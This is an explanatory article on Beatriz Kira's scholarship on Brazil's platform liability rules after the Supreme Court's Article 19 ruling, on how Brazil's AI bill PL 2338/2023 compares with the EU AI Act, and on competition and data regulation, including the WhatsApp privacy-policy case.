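# Beatriz Kira on Brazil's AI bill and comparative digital regulation

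## Who Beatriz Kira is, and her work on platform liability in Brazil

Beatriz Kira is a Brazilian legal scholar who teaches at the University of Sussex in England. She studies how governments regulate digital platforms such as social networks, search engines and online marketplaces, and much of her work compares Brazilian law with that of the European Union and the United Kingdom. According to the University of Sussex's *Duty of care and platform regulation* page, she spoke at a hearing of Brazil's Attorney General's Office in January 2025 about protecting women and girls online and what Brazil might learn from British law. That September, she gave evidence to a UK House of Lords committee about the systems that recommend content to users.

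She holds a doctorate in economic law and political economy from the University of São Paulo and took a master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute in 2017–18. She then held postdoctoral posts at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and at University College London. According to Insper's *Beatriz Kira* profile, she is still affiliated with UCL's Digital Speech Lab and teaches at Sciences Po in Paris. The University of Oxford's *Dr Beatriz Kira* page lists her as a past consultant to CADE, Brazil's competition authority. That experience may partly explain why her writing on online speech keeps returning to the market power of the companies that carry it.

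Most of the work described here comes from a project Kira leads with Ivar Hartmann, a law professor at Insper, a university in São Paulo. The British Academy funds the project, with UK government support, to study the "duty of care" as a way of regulating platforms. A duty of care here is a legal duty to run a service in a way that reduces foreseeable harm, rather than liability for each harmful post. According to the British Academy's *Platform regulation in Brazil and in the UK* page, the project aims to use British experience to inform Brazil's approach.

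Debates about laws of this kind often refer to the Brussels effect, legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. This can happen when companies adopt one worldwide system that satisfies the EU, because it costs them less than a different system for each country, or when governments copy EU statutes. These debates also often refer to the Global South, a loose name for developing and middle-income countries that Kira applies to Brazil. The conference paper *Between Courts and Congress* (Hartmann and Kira, 2025) presents the Brazilian case as a lesson for other Global South countries, especially those with polarised politics and little capacity to regulate.

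### Article 19 and the attempts to replace it

Brazil's Congress passed the Marco Civil da Internet, often called the country's internet bill of rights, in 2014, after years of public consultation. Under Article 19, a platform had to pay for harm done by a user's post only if it had disobeyed a judge's order to remove that specific post. The order had to identify the content clearly, which Brazil's Superior Court of Justice took to mean giving its exact web address. *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil?* (2025), a history of the law, traces Article 19 to earlier court decisions that had exposed platforms to damages once somebody complained. Reformers thought those decisions gave companies a reason to delete whatever anyone objected to.

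The scheme had two exceptions. Copyright stayed outside it because rights holders had lobbied hard enough to hold up the whole bill. For intimate images shared without consent, Article 21 made a platform liable if it ignored a notice from the victim, even without a court order.

The Marco Civil barely addressed how platforms rank, recommend and sell reach for posts. That gap became more important after 8 January 2023, when supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed the seats of government in Brasília. The new government of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became convinced that online content had helped cause the attack, and violent attacks on schools in the following months strengthened its view. Kira (2023) recounted in *In Brazil, Platform Regulation Takes Center Stage* that by April the Ministry of Justice had used consumer law to order platforms to assess risks and to remove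 content immediately when authorities asked.

The government also sought changes to Bill 2630/2020, known as the Fake News Bill, which the Senate had passed in 2020 and the Chamber of Deputies was still debating. Brito Cruz, Kira and Hartmann (2025) describe the May 2023 version in *Duty of care and regulation of digital platforms*. That version included a duty of care, which the executive had proposed with the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act in mind. Platforms would have had to act diligently against illegal content such as terrorism, incitement to suicide, crimes against children and attempted coups. Authorities would have used risk assessments and transparency reports to judge platforms' overall effort, and would not have punished them for isolated posts. The text did not specify who those authorities would be. Opposition parties blocked a vote, and the bill has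 been stalled since 2023.

On 30 August 2024, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Federal Court ordered X, formerly Twitter, suspended across Brazil. The company had disobeyed several orders to remove content and suspend accounts, and Hartmann and Kira say it was deliberately avoiding being served legal papers in the country. The block lasted several weeks.

### When a platform is liable now

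On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court held, by eight votes to three, that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. The court's summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, describes the two older disputes joined in the case. In one, somebody created a fake Facebook profile in another person's name and used it to insult people. Facebook left the profile up after a complaint through its reporting tool, then deleted it when a court intervened. In the other, the social network Orkut refused to delete a community whose members called a teacher ugly and insufferable.

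Thirteen motions for clarification followed, and the court settled the final wording on 17 June 2026. Coutinho (2026), in *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras*, reported a unanimous vote on the consolidated text, though individual justices lost on particular points. That text appears in TRF6's *Informativo N. 074/2026* (2026), a bulletin of one of Brazil's federal regional courts. To find out whether a platform owes damages, one can take its rules in this order:

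1. **Private channels.** Article 19 still applies in full to private messages and personal email, to closed video or voice meetings, and to services that do not interfere in what circulates. Liability begins only when the provider disobeys a court order.
2. **Attacks on honour.** Defamation, slander and insult also still require a court order. Once a court has found a statement offensive, however, every social network must remove identical copies on notice.
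3. **Paid or artificial reach.** If somebody paid to promote unlawful content, or spread it by artificial means, the law presumes that the platform was at fault even if nobody complained. The platform can rebut this by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time.
4. **Grave crimes.** A closed list covers terrorism, attacks on the democratic order, inducement to suicide or self-harm, incitement to discrimination, crimes against women because of their sex, sexual and other grave crimes against children, and human trafficking. Platforms must remove such content immediately, without waiting for notice. They pay under this rule only for a "systemic failure", meaning that they lacked adequate measures to prevent or remove it. Adequate measures are those that give the highest level of safety the state of the art allows for that kind of service.
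5. **Everything else unlawful, and fake accounts.** The rule of Article 21 now applies. A platform that leaves the content up after notice is liable together with its author, unless it can show, after a careful review, reasonable doubt that the content was illegal. A single post from the list of grave crimes also falls under this rule.

Marketplaces answer under consumer law instead. Nowhere does the court impose strict liability, that is, liability without fault.

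In a hypothetical case, a man uploads a video urging his neighbours to drive the members of a temple of Candomblé, an Afro-Brazilian religion, out of town. Under the old rule, the temple's priestess reports the video, but the platform does nothing. She goes to court, and months later a judge orders the platform to remove the video at its exact URL. The platform deletes it that afternoon and owes her nothing for the months it was online.

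Under the new rule, the platform can become liable once she reports the video. If its reviewers leave the video up and a court later finds, with no reasonable doubt, that it incites religious discrimination, the platform and the man are jointly liable for damages. If he had paid to promote the video, the court would presume the platform was at fault even without a report. If thousands of copies spread and the company had no adequate means of catching them, she could argue systemic failure. But if the man had merely called her a thief, the old rule would apply and she would need to go to a judge. The teacher on Orkut would also need a judge if her case arose today, but the person impersonated on Facebook would not.

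### What Kira means by a duty of care

Kira set out her position before the ruling, in an article of April 2023. She argued that laws built on fixed lists of forbidden content lead to "whack-a-mole", and that vague lists are worse, because platforms will delete lawful speech to be safe. She wanted rules about how platforms govern themselves, including internal procedures for handling different kinds of problem and responses short of deleting a post, such as reducing its reach. She also wanted the debate to cover the economic power of the largest companies. She wrote that a government that thought only about Article 19 would miss the chance to discuss any of this.

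The policy brief of January 2025 gives more detail on how regulation should be designed, but it needs careful reading as evidence of her own opinions because most of it relays what participants thought at a workshop of 28 experts, held in São Paulo under a rule of anonymity. The closing section brings these views together and concludes that Brazil needs new legislation on the risks that platforms' business models create, with duties to be transparent and to find and reduce risk. It says scholars should develop the duty of care as a matter of administrative law, separate from claims for damages. It also says the authorities in charge must have technical expertise and be independent of both government and business, and that civil society should help build the system.

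One episode in the brief supports looking beyond single posts and accounts. During the 2024 race for mayor of São Paulo, courts repeatedly ordered the removal of profiles belonging to Pablo Marçal, an influencer and candidate. His third profile gained nearly a million followers within two hours, since removing an account does not change the systems that rebuild its audience.

The separation from damages claims is the hardest and most important part of the argument. *Platform Duty of Care after the Supreme Court Ruling* (Hartmann, Costa and colleagues, 2025), which Kira co-wrote, reviews 58 works of Brazilian legal scholarship to see what a duty of care already means there. It identifies two forms. The first is a duty about process, as in the anti-corruption law, which requires a company to run a serious programme against bribery but not to guarantee that no employee ever pays a bribe. An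 authority can punish a bad programme. The second is a duty about outcomes. Under the consumer code, a seller whose defective product injures somebody must pay however careful it was, and the matter usually reaches a court after the harm.

A process duty would broadly require a platform to examine its own service for risks, take measures against them and publish what it has done. A regulator would judge the whole effort, so a single bad post would not prove a breach, but the regulator could impose a penalty even if no victim had come forward. In Hartmann and colleagues' reading, the Supreme Court mixed the two forms by requiring preventive measures but making platforms liable for damages if they lack them. The Court also did not define the failure that triggers payment. Judges might look at the scale of the harm, repeated omissions or weaknesses in the preventive systems, and they may well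 choose differently from one another.

This affects what Brazil can borrow from the United Kingdom. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to identify risks and adapt their systems to reduce them, and Kira and her co-authors find this focus on systems useful. Britain's institutions are harder to copy. Its regulator, Ofcom, issues codes and guidance under the Act, but participants in the São Paulo workshop saw no comparable body in Brazil. The data protection authority, the ANPD, was still establishing itself, and the telecommunications agency had no experience of content moderation. Participants also asked whether *dever de cuidado*, the literal translation of "duty of care", was the right name for the British idea, since Brazilian lawyers already use the term in arguments about damages. The court's hybrid suggests this concern was justified.

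Kira said in 2023 that Brazil should fit its rules to its own circumstances and not copy them from other jurisdictions. She has since compared Brazilian and foreign rules in detail. *Decentralising platform regulation* (Kira, 2025), for example, examines how the design of regulatory intermediaries in the EU's Digital Services Act and in Brazil's Bill 2630 affects content moderation. The comparison with Britain is still mainly about design, and Brazil would be borrowing a promising structure whose results are uncertain. According to the project's own funding page, there is too little research on how to turn duties of care into workable rules, and it is an open question whether such a duty is enough for platforms driven by algorithms.

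Hartmann and colleagues see a limited role for courts. They argue that judges can state constitutional principles and set a minimum standard of care for platforms, but lack the authority and the means to build a system of monitoring and sanctions, so Congress has to define the duties and choose the regulator. In *Dever de cuidado e plataformas de internet no Brasil*, a second policy brief that Kira co-wrote, Costa, Brito Cruz and colleagues (2025) ask the executive to send Congress a bill with a clear duty of care and a competent regulator. They ask Congress to write specific rules that bind companies in advance, rather than vague principles, and judges to follow the Supreme Court's precedent consistently.

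The same brief calls for better coordination among agencies, which Kira had urged in 2023. The practical reason is that the consumer secretariat, the telecommunications agency and the ANPD have each been imposing their own duties on platforms under different laws, with nobody responsible for the whole.

### The case against

Article 19 was originally defended on free-expression grounds, and its opening words give preventing censorship as a purpose. Itabira Online reported during the vote that Justice André Mendonça, one of the three dissenters, kept to that defence, arguing that platforms bear no responsibility for their users' exercise of free speech. ARTIGO 19 (2025), a free-expression group not named after the Brazilian provision, pointed out that the notice rule, previously an exception for intimate images, now covers any crime or unlawful act except offences against honour.

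A company that receives a complaint must therefore decide whether the content is lawful. Its incentives are uneven because it may owe damages for wrongly leaving a post up but pays nothing for wrongly removing one under the grave-crimes rule, although a judge may order that post restored. The exception for honour protects a good deal of political criticism. The court also added a defence of reasonable doubt in 2026, which lets platforms leave some disputed posts up, depending on what judges accept as doubt.

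Kira shares the concern about over-removal, and her approach partly addresses it. If a regulator judges a platform's whole system, the platform isn't penalized for any single post, so it has less reason to delete posts in a hurry. This applies better to the bill she wanted than to the court's ruling, because the ruling's general notice rule still works post by post.

A second objection is that the justices wrote a statute. The final text has fourteen numbered points, a closed list of crimes and a compliance deadline. ARTIGO 19 says the court took on a role that Congress had left empty. The court's defence is that Article 19 left a constitutional gap and that the court's rules apply only until Congress legislates, which it asked Congress to do. Cortez and Pilati also read the decision as recognising a partial omission in the law and setting standards for interpreting it.

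Kira's work with Hartmann partly supports the critics. In a conference paper written before the ruling, they predicted that no outcome in the case could deal with algorithmic amplification or systemic misinformation, because civil liability was the wrong tool for either. The weak point of their alternative is that it depends on Congress, which had been deadlocked over Bill 2630 for years. Some workshop participants doubted that Congress would ever agree to create a regulator.

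The fear of state control has the strongest evidence. Ten days before the 2022 presidential runoff, the Superior Electoral Court gave itself the power to order platforms to remove content within two hours. *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil?* describes a post-election order blocking dozens of accounts that had shared posts by Carla Zambelli, a member of Congress who was praising road blockades. At least two of the account holders had shared her posts to condemn them, and their accounts stayed blocked for three months. A year before the election, by contrast, Bolsonaro had issued a provisional measure that would have stopped platforms from moderating most misinformation, but Congress rejected it and the Supreme Court suspended it.

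These acts of courts and presidents show that Brazilian authorities of different political leanings will use such powers, though not what an independent regulator would do. Kira made the same point in 2023, warning that a platform law would outlast Lula's government and that less democratic successors could misuse it. Her safeguards are duties about process, which leave officials fewer decisions to make about particular speech, and a regulator that ministers do not control. One workshop participant objected that a new agency would only duplicate the courts. The authors replied that this confuses compensation, which is a matter for judges, with supervision of a whole industry.

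### Platform law in late 2026

Congress did legislate to protect children online. The Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, or ECA Digital, became law in September 2025 and took effect in March 2026. It applies to services that children and adolescents can use, requires privacy-protecting default settings and tools for parents, and prohibits manipulative or addictive design. Congress passed it weeks after a YouTuber known as Felca caused an outcry with videos about the sexual exploitation of children on social media. The law is closer than the Supreme Court's ruling to the preventive regulation that Kira favours, although Hartmann and colleagues complained that it did not make clear which authority would supervise it.

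For everyone else, the rules come from judges and the executive. The Supreme Court gave platforms 60 days from 18 June 2026, until mid-August, to put the duty of care for grave crimes into practice. Two presidential decrees took effect on 20 July. According to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Brazil New Platform Liability Decrees* (2026), they require platforms to have a legal representative in Brazil, keep a permanent channel for reporting unlawful content and actively prevent its mass circulation. The firm notes that the decrees cover AI content services as well as social networks and search engines, but exempt email, private messaging and closed video calls from the duty of care. A decree is quicker to issue than a statute, but a later president can revoke it more easily.

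Some of the gaps that Kira and her co-authors identified in 2025 remain. Trench Rossi Watanabe's *Brazilian Supreme Court refines its decision on application providers' liability* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, lists points that the justices discussed but left out of the final text: what a valid notice must contain, how obvious the illegality must be before the duty of care applies, and how quickly platforms must respond. Supervision is also falling to the ANPD, which has many other duties. In the Inter-American Dialogue's *Q&A with Natalia Paiva*, Paiva, a fellow of that Washington think tank, says the agency's new responsibilities include ECA Digital, and that it would also have a central role under the AI bill now in the Chamber of Deputies. She warns that its staff, budget and expertise need to keep pace.

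## Is Brazil's AI bill a copy of the EU AI Act?

PL 2338/2023, the bill that would give the ANPD its central role, proposes a general law on artificial intelligence. According to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it, and the Senate sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, three months after passing it. EU lawmakers developed the EU AI Act over the same years, and it entered into force in August 2024. Both use risk-based regulation, in which the rules get stricter as the likely harm from a system's use increases. The two texts are similar enough that a reader could easily mistake the Brazilian one for a translation.

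Kira disputes that reading in a short article with Laura Schertel Mendes, a Brazilian data protection scholar. *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* (Mendes and Kira, 2023) argues that the bill is also rights-based, meaning that it gives affected people enforceable rights, such as explanation, contestation and human review. Mendes was rapporteur of the commission of jurists that drafted the text. The article praises the commission's work without mentioning her role, so it is best read as a case made partly by one of the bill's drafters.

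### The argument

Mendes and Kira begin by acknowledging that the bill and the EU Act have much in common. Both use a broad definition of AI that follows the OECD's, list similar high-risk uses, and ban uses whose risk is unacceptable, such as social scoring. In both, the duties depend on the level of risk.

Mendes and Kira say the bill differs from the EU AI Act in what it allows people affected by AI systems to do. Everyone who deals with an AI system has a right to information and transparency. If the system has a significant impact or produces legal effects, the person can also contest the result and ask for human intervention, through the courts or an administrative body. Mendes and Kira call this "informational due process", by analogy with a defendant's right to a fair hearing. They say the same concern for rights explains why the bill has its own civil liability rules for both suppliers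 and operators of AI systems.

Mendes and Kira conclude from conditions in Brazil that the bill is neither a legal transplant nor a mere reflection of the Brussels effect. Brazil is one of the world's most unequal countries, Black women have its lowest incomes, and police violence falls disproportionately on Black people. Facial recognition has led to numerous wrongful arrests, and Mendes and Kira report that 90% of the people arrested through it in 2019 were Black.

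The 90% figure counts arrests, not mistaken arrests, so it supports less than it may seem to. Black and mixed-race people make up about 55% of Brazilians, so the gap is large, but the figure alone doesn't show how much of it comes from software errors, biased policing or where the police put their cameras. This may not matter much for the argument, since a person wrongly arrested needs a remedy whatever the cause.

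The step from inequality to individual rights is weaker, because someone who cannot afford a lawyer is poorly placed to contest an algorithm's decision, and people often do not know that an algorithm was involved. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a Brazilian coalition of digital rights groups, was also worried about structural discrimination, but its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) emphasised the need for active responsibility from the design of a system onwards. Mendes and Kira would probably not disagree, because they describe algorithmic impact assessments as the foundation of any risk-based approach. This emphasis also fits Kira's work on platforms, where she wants a regulator to judge a company's whole system. But it means that much of the protection they value comes from the part of the bill that most resembles European law.

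### Three texts side by side

The comparison has changed since 2023. Mendes and Kira wrote about the bill as Pacheco introduced it and the EU Act as it stood after negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, before the final text was published. The Senate then rewrote the Brazilian bill.

| | Bill of May 2023 | Senate text of December 2024 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Definition of AI** | A system that infers how to reach given objectives, by machine learning or logic | A machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs | Nearly the same as the Senate text |
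| **Banned uses** | Harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring by the state | Adds autonomous weapons and crime prediction, among others | Similar core; also bans social scoring by companies and most emotion recognition at work and school |
| **High-risk list** | Includes hiring, education, credit, health, justice and policing | Similar in outline; leaves out social media recommendation | Similar in outline; adds AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
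| **Individual rights** | Information and explanation; contestation and human review where effects are significant | Information for everyone; explanation, contestation and review for high-risk systems | Complaint to an authority; explanation for most high-risk uses |
| **Impact assessment** | For every high-risk system | For every high-risk system | On fundamental rights, mainly for public bodies, public services, credit and insurance |
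| **Liability** | Without fault for high-risk systems; presumed fault for others | Existing civil and consumer law | None in the Act; other EU and national law applies |
| **Regulator** | The executive would choose one | A national system that the ANPD coordinates | National authorities, plus the Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models |

The definition of AI is the clearest evidence of borrowing. The 2023 bill refers to inferring how to achieve a given set of objectives through machine learning or logic and knowledge representation. EU governments were negotiating almost the same wording in 2022, while the jurists were drafting the bill. When the EU changed its definition to follow the OECD's revised one, the Senate's text changed in the same direction.

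The order of the chapters shows a difference in emphasis. Brazil's bill sets out rights right after the preliminary provisions and before the categories of risk, according to *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), a guide to the bill from FIEMG, the industry federation of Minas Gerais. The EU Act puts the rights of affected people near the end, in a chapter on monitoring and enforcement.

The Senate's version would ban more uses of AI than the 2023 draft. Vilela, writing in the Brasília newspaper BSB Capital, highlighted the bans on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention and on systems that predict crime. The EU Act does not apply to military systems, and it bans crime prediction only when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits.

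### A wrongful arrest under each law

Suppose police cameras at a street carnival match a woman's face to the photo on someone else's arrest warrant. Officers arrest her, and a judge releases her two days later.

Under the 2023 bill, the police could not have used the cameras in this way until Congress passed a specific federal law. Even then, a judge would have had to authorise the search in an individual criminal case, and an officer would have had to check the match before anybody acted on it. Afterwards, the woman could have asked for an explanation, contested the match and had a person review it. She could also have claimed damages without proving that anyone was careless. Brazil's constitution already makes the state pay for harm its agents cause, whether or not they were at fault, so the bill would mainly have given her a claim against the company that supplied the software.

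The Senate text bans live biometric identification in public places, but it makes an exception for carrying out arrest warrants, which is what these cameras were doing. She would keep her rights to explanation, contestation and review if the system counted as high-risk. Her claim against the supplier would follow ordinary civil law. A judge could shift the burden of proof to the supplier if how the system worked made it too hard for her to prove her case.

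In an EU country, the police could search live for a suspect only if national law allowed it, the offence was on a list of serious crimes, and a judge or independent authority had approved. A warrant for shoplifting would not be enough. The police also could not take a decision against her based on the system's output alone. She could complain to the supervising authority and ask the police to explain what part the system had played, though national law can restrict that right. She could seek compensation under the EU's rules on police data and under national law. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers claims against software suppliers for injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damaged property, but not for being held in a cell for two days.

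For the harm that Mendes and Kira put first, the 2023 draft was roughly as strict as the EU on police cameras and more generous on compensation. The Senate's version is less strict than the EU on police cameras and drops most of what made the draft more generous on compensation.

### How much of the contrast survives

Mendes and Kira's sharpest claim was that the Brazilian bill guarantees rights to individuals and the EU Act does not. That is too strong a claim about the final Act. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, and Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk system played in it. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained neither right.

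The EU rights are still more limited than the Brazilian ones. The authority considers complaints under Article 85 as part of its own supervision, but complainants are not entitled to any particular outcome. Article 86 provides a right to an explanation but not to a review.

European data protection law accounts for much of the remaining difference. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person facing a significant decision made entirely by machine can generally demand human intervention and contest the result. In December 2023, two weeks before Mendes and Kira published, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A European refused a loan therefore has something close to the "informational due process" that the Brazilian bill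 promises, but under the GDPR rather than the AI Act.

Brazil also has a data protection law, modelled on the GDPR, that lets people request a review of fully automated decisions. But it does not require a human to carry out the review, because Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement in 2019, and it largely excludes public security. These gaps may best explain why the drafters put individual rights in the AI bill. The EU could write an AI law mostly about product safety because its other laws already provided such rights. This explanation supports Mendes and Kira's view that the bill responds to Brazilian conditions, though those conditions include gaps in existing law as much as inequality.

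The Senate replaced the bill's original liability rules, which Mendes and Kira had presented as a consequence of its rights-based approach, with references to the civil code and the consumer code. The European Commission similarly announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive. Neither the bill nor the EU AI Act now has its own liability regime, although the Senate's rule on the burden of proof keeps part of the original idea.

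Mendes and Kira anticipated the problem with leaving out recommender systems. They noted that the EU chose not to list social media recommendation as high-risk, reasoning that its Digital Services Act already dealt with the risks. Brazil had no such law, since Bill 2630 was stalled. Drafts of the AI bill in 2024 listed large-scale content recommendation as high-risk, but the Senate removed it before the vote. Brazil's bill therefore has the same omission as the EU's Act, without the law the EU used to justify it. The Supreme Court's later ruling on platforms has little effect on ordinary ranking.

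Other fears did not come true. In December 2023 Senator Marcos Pontes proposed a version without the chapters on rights and governance and without impact assessments. Mendes and Kira called this a setback, but the text that the Senate approved kept all of these. According to Brasil de Fato (2024), that text resulted from nearly 200 amendments and an agreement among the parties, and the committee passed it without a recorded vote. Some supporters of stronger protections were dissatisfied. A commentary in Brasil de Fato on the version read out on 28 November 2024 accused the government of helping to dismantle a proposal that could have made Brazil a global reference point.

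The bill has moved further from the EU's approach on copyright. Caldero (2026) reported in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* that it would require AI developers to pay rights holders. EU law lets rights holders opt out of data mining of their work, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect that choice, but neither creates a general right to payment. Mendes and Kira did not discuss copyright, but this difference is now among the better evidence for their conclusion.

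### Other readings of the European influence

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, argues that the bill reflects EU influence and would burden innovation in Brazil. The table partly supports this view, since a Brazilian start-up would have to classify its systems and assess their impact much as a European one does. Nobody has yet applied the law, so there is no data on whether that burden would outweigh the harm avoided. The Senate's changes also weaken the criticism somewhat, because they removed several of the duties that companies liked least.

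Ben Crum, a political scientist, treats the EU Act as one of several experiments that other governments can learn from, and doubts that it will simply become the world's standard. Brazil fits this picture fairly well. Its legislators took the European structure, added rights and payment for copyright, and tried a stricter liability rule before dropping it. This view also allows for a law to be both borrowed and home-grown, whereas the word "copy" suggests it must be one or the other. Mendes and Kira deny only that the bill is a *mere* reflection of Brussels, so their claim is compatible with a great deal of European influence.

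Marco Almada and Anca Radu argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024) that the EU Act is built largely like product safety law, a method designed for things such as toys and machinery, and that this method is an imperfect way to protect fundamental rights. If other countries adopt it, the Brussels effect may spread those shortcomings, so success in exporting the Act could undermine the values behind it. Brazil's 2023 bill seems to address part of this problem, because it added rights and liability rules to the European structure. The Senate's cuts to these features make the warning more relevant to Brazil.

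The other half of the Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules through companies' own choices, and none of these readings tests it. Doing so would require evidence about what firms do in Brazil, and Mendes and Kira offer none. They also do not compare Brazil with any other developing country. Their article shows that one large country of the Global South, with a data protection authority and a commission of specialist lawyers, could adapt a European model to its own purposes. Smaller states with fewer lawyers and less bargaining power may have to adopt more of the model unchanged, or may go without a general AI law.

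### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

Mendes and Kira correctly predicted that the bill would spend a long time in Congress. A special committee of the Chamber held 12 public hearings on it between 20 May and 30 September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In late 2025 the government sent Congress a companion bill on the regulatory system. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose laws that organise executive bodies, so a regulator created by a senator's bill could have been challenged in court.

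Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, then tried to speed up the bill. PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026) reported that he planned a committee vote by 9 June and a full Chamber vote by the end of the month. On 9 June, he ruled out a vote that week. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that he did so because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, other business was blocking the agenda, and the Chamber needed to talk to the Senate first. These talks matter because any amendment sends the bill back to the Senate, which can accept the Chamber's changes or restore its own wording.

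By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached. No report of a vote had appeared by early December.

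Meanwhile, deputies have advanced narrower or competing texts. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reported that in June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of consumers who use AI, which provides for human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination. In August the communications committee approved PL 2668/2025, a rival general framework. According to Grupo de Diarios América's *Brasil foca mais em risco imediato do que no ‘existencial’*, reprinted from the newspaper O Globo, the bill would make the ANPD the main regulator, require regular audits of high-risk systems, and set prison terms of up to eight years for using unlabelled AI content in fraud, election manipulation and certain other crimes. The bill must pass three more committees before it reaches the floor. Human review and scrutiny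 for bias recur in these texts, which suggests that the rights Mendes and Kira defended have support beyond the original bill.

All of them are short of time, because a new Congress takes office in February 2027. Fleck and Martins (2026), in *Will Brazil Approve Digital Markets Bill Before New Congress Takes Office?*, expect it to make any regulation of technology extremely difficult. The Liberal Party, the party of the Bolsonaro family, will be the largest, with 121 of the 513 deputies and 28 of the 81 senators. It may win the presidency of either house, which controls what comes to a vote. The outgoing Chamber can still act when its leaders agree. *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (The Rio Times, 2026) reported that it has just passed the government's digital markets bill. An amended AI bill would need the Senate's agreement as well.

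## Competition, data and the power of large technology firms

The digital markets bill that the Chamber has just passed would give CADE, the competition authority, new powers over a handful of very large companies. Kira has argued publicly for the bill, and part of her reasoning comes from an article on data and market power published four years before the government proposed the bill. In that article, *Regulating digital ecosystems*, Kira, Sinha and Srinivasan (2021) asked how competition law, which developed around prices, should deal with companies that charge their users nothing.

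### How data becomes market power

An online marketplace collects data on all the buyers and sellers who use it, not just on one shop's customers. It can use that data to improve its service and target advertising, which attracts more users, who supply more data. A company with several services can also combine the data each one collects about a person, infer things the person never disclosed, and use what it learns to enter a neighbouring market. As a result, a newcomer without data may never catch up, even if its technology is better.

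Competition authorities often define a market by asking whether customers would leave if a company raised its price slightly, but this test makes little sense when the service is free. Kira and colleagues argue that users of a search engine or social network provide personal data instead of money, and that a dominant company can in effect overcharge them by collecting more data than they would accept if they had an alternative. An authority can also treat lost privacy as lower quality and ask whether users would leave if quality fell slightly.

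People gain a great deal from free services, as Kira and colleagues acknowledge. Data is also harder to measure than money, because users of the same app hand over different amounts and some may welcome personalised results that others dislike. Kira and colleagues reply that price analysis also relies on assumptions about what consumers want, and that data protection law already defines which kinds of collection are acceptable. This gives an authority a standard to apply, but not a way to measure how much harm a breach causes.

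### Where privacy and competition pull apart

According to the article, competition law and data protection law usually support each other. Companies with strong rivals have a reason to compete on privacy, as the search engine DuckDuckGo does. The article cites a study of 140 websites, which found that sites without strong competition were more likely to ask for extra personal information.

Promoting competition and protecting privacy sometimes conflict. If an authority makes a dominant company share its data with rivals, more companies end up holding people's personal information. Strict privacy rules can also entrench large companies. Apple's iOS 14 made other companies' apps ask users for permission before tracking them, but exempted Apple's own apps. Apps that lost advertising income would probably start charging fees, and Apple took 15–30% of those. The GDPR led small publishers that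 could not afford to build their own consent tools to adopt Google's, which tied them more closely to Google's advertising business.

These examples show how entrenchment could happen, but they are weaker evidence of its size. Apple's change was only months old, and the article relied on a forecast of its effects. The article also warned that Google would strengthen its position by blocking third-party cookies in Chrome, but Google later abandoned the plan.

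Kira and colleagues propose that competition authorities consider data protection in their decisions. An authority could count control of data when it measures market power, treat privacy as part of quality when it reviews a merger, and require merged companies to keep their databases separate. It could also treat a breach of data protection law as evidence that a dominant company is exploiting its users. Their model is Germany's case against Facebook, in which the competition authority found that the company had abused its dominance by combining data from different services without valid consent. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a competition authority may examine compliance with the GDPR, but said it must cooperate with the data protection authorities. The proposal therefore depends on cooperation between agencies, which Kira later studied in Brazil.

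### Four authorities and one privacy policy

In January 2021, WhatsApp told its Brazilian users, about 146 million, to accept new terms by 8 February or risk losing the app. WhatsApp had been sharing user data with Facebook, its owner, since 2016, but many users thought the sharing was about to start. The new terms mostly described existing practice and added services for businesses. After a complaint from Idec, a consumer group, four federal bodies took up the matter together: the competition authority (CADE), the data protection authority (ANPD), the National Consumer Secretariat (Senacon) and the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office (MPF).

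*Inter-agency coordination and digital platform regulation* (Kira, 2024) reconstructs what happened from official documents and nine interviews held in March 2022 with current and former staff of the four bodies. In May 2021, the bodies had jointly asked WhatsApp to postpone the new terms, keep the app open to people who refused them, and carry out the ANPD's recommendations on risk assessment, transparency and security. They also asked Facebook not to process data collected by WhatsApp until the bodies had reached a decision.

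The bodies already had bilateral cooperation agreements, but these were generic and did not mention digital platforms. The joint work began when officials who knew one another arranged a meeting. One interviewee said the case "happened because of the people who were in the four places", and another called formal agreements necessary but not sufficient. Officials also feared issuing contradictory orders, and some wanted to be seen acting against a large technology company.

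The cooperation ended in partial disagreement in May 2022. The ANPD found that WhatsApp had followed its recommendations, but the agency opened a separate inquiry into data sharing with Facebook. Senacon and CADE saw no need for further action. The MPF doubted that WhatsApp could justify all its data processing by its own "legitimate interest" rather than users' consent, and decided to investigate for itself.

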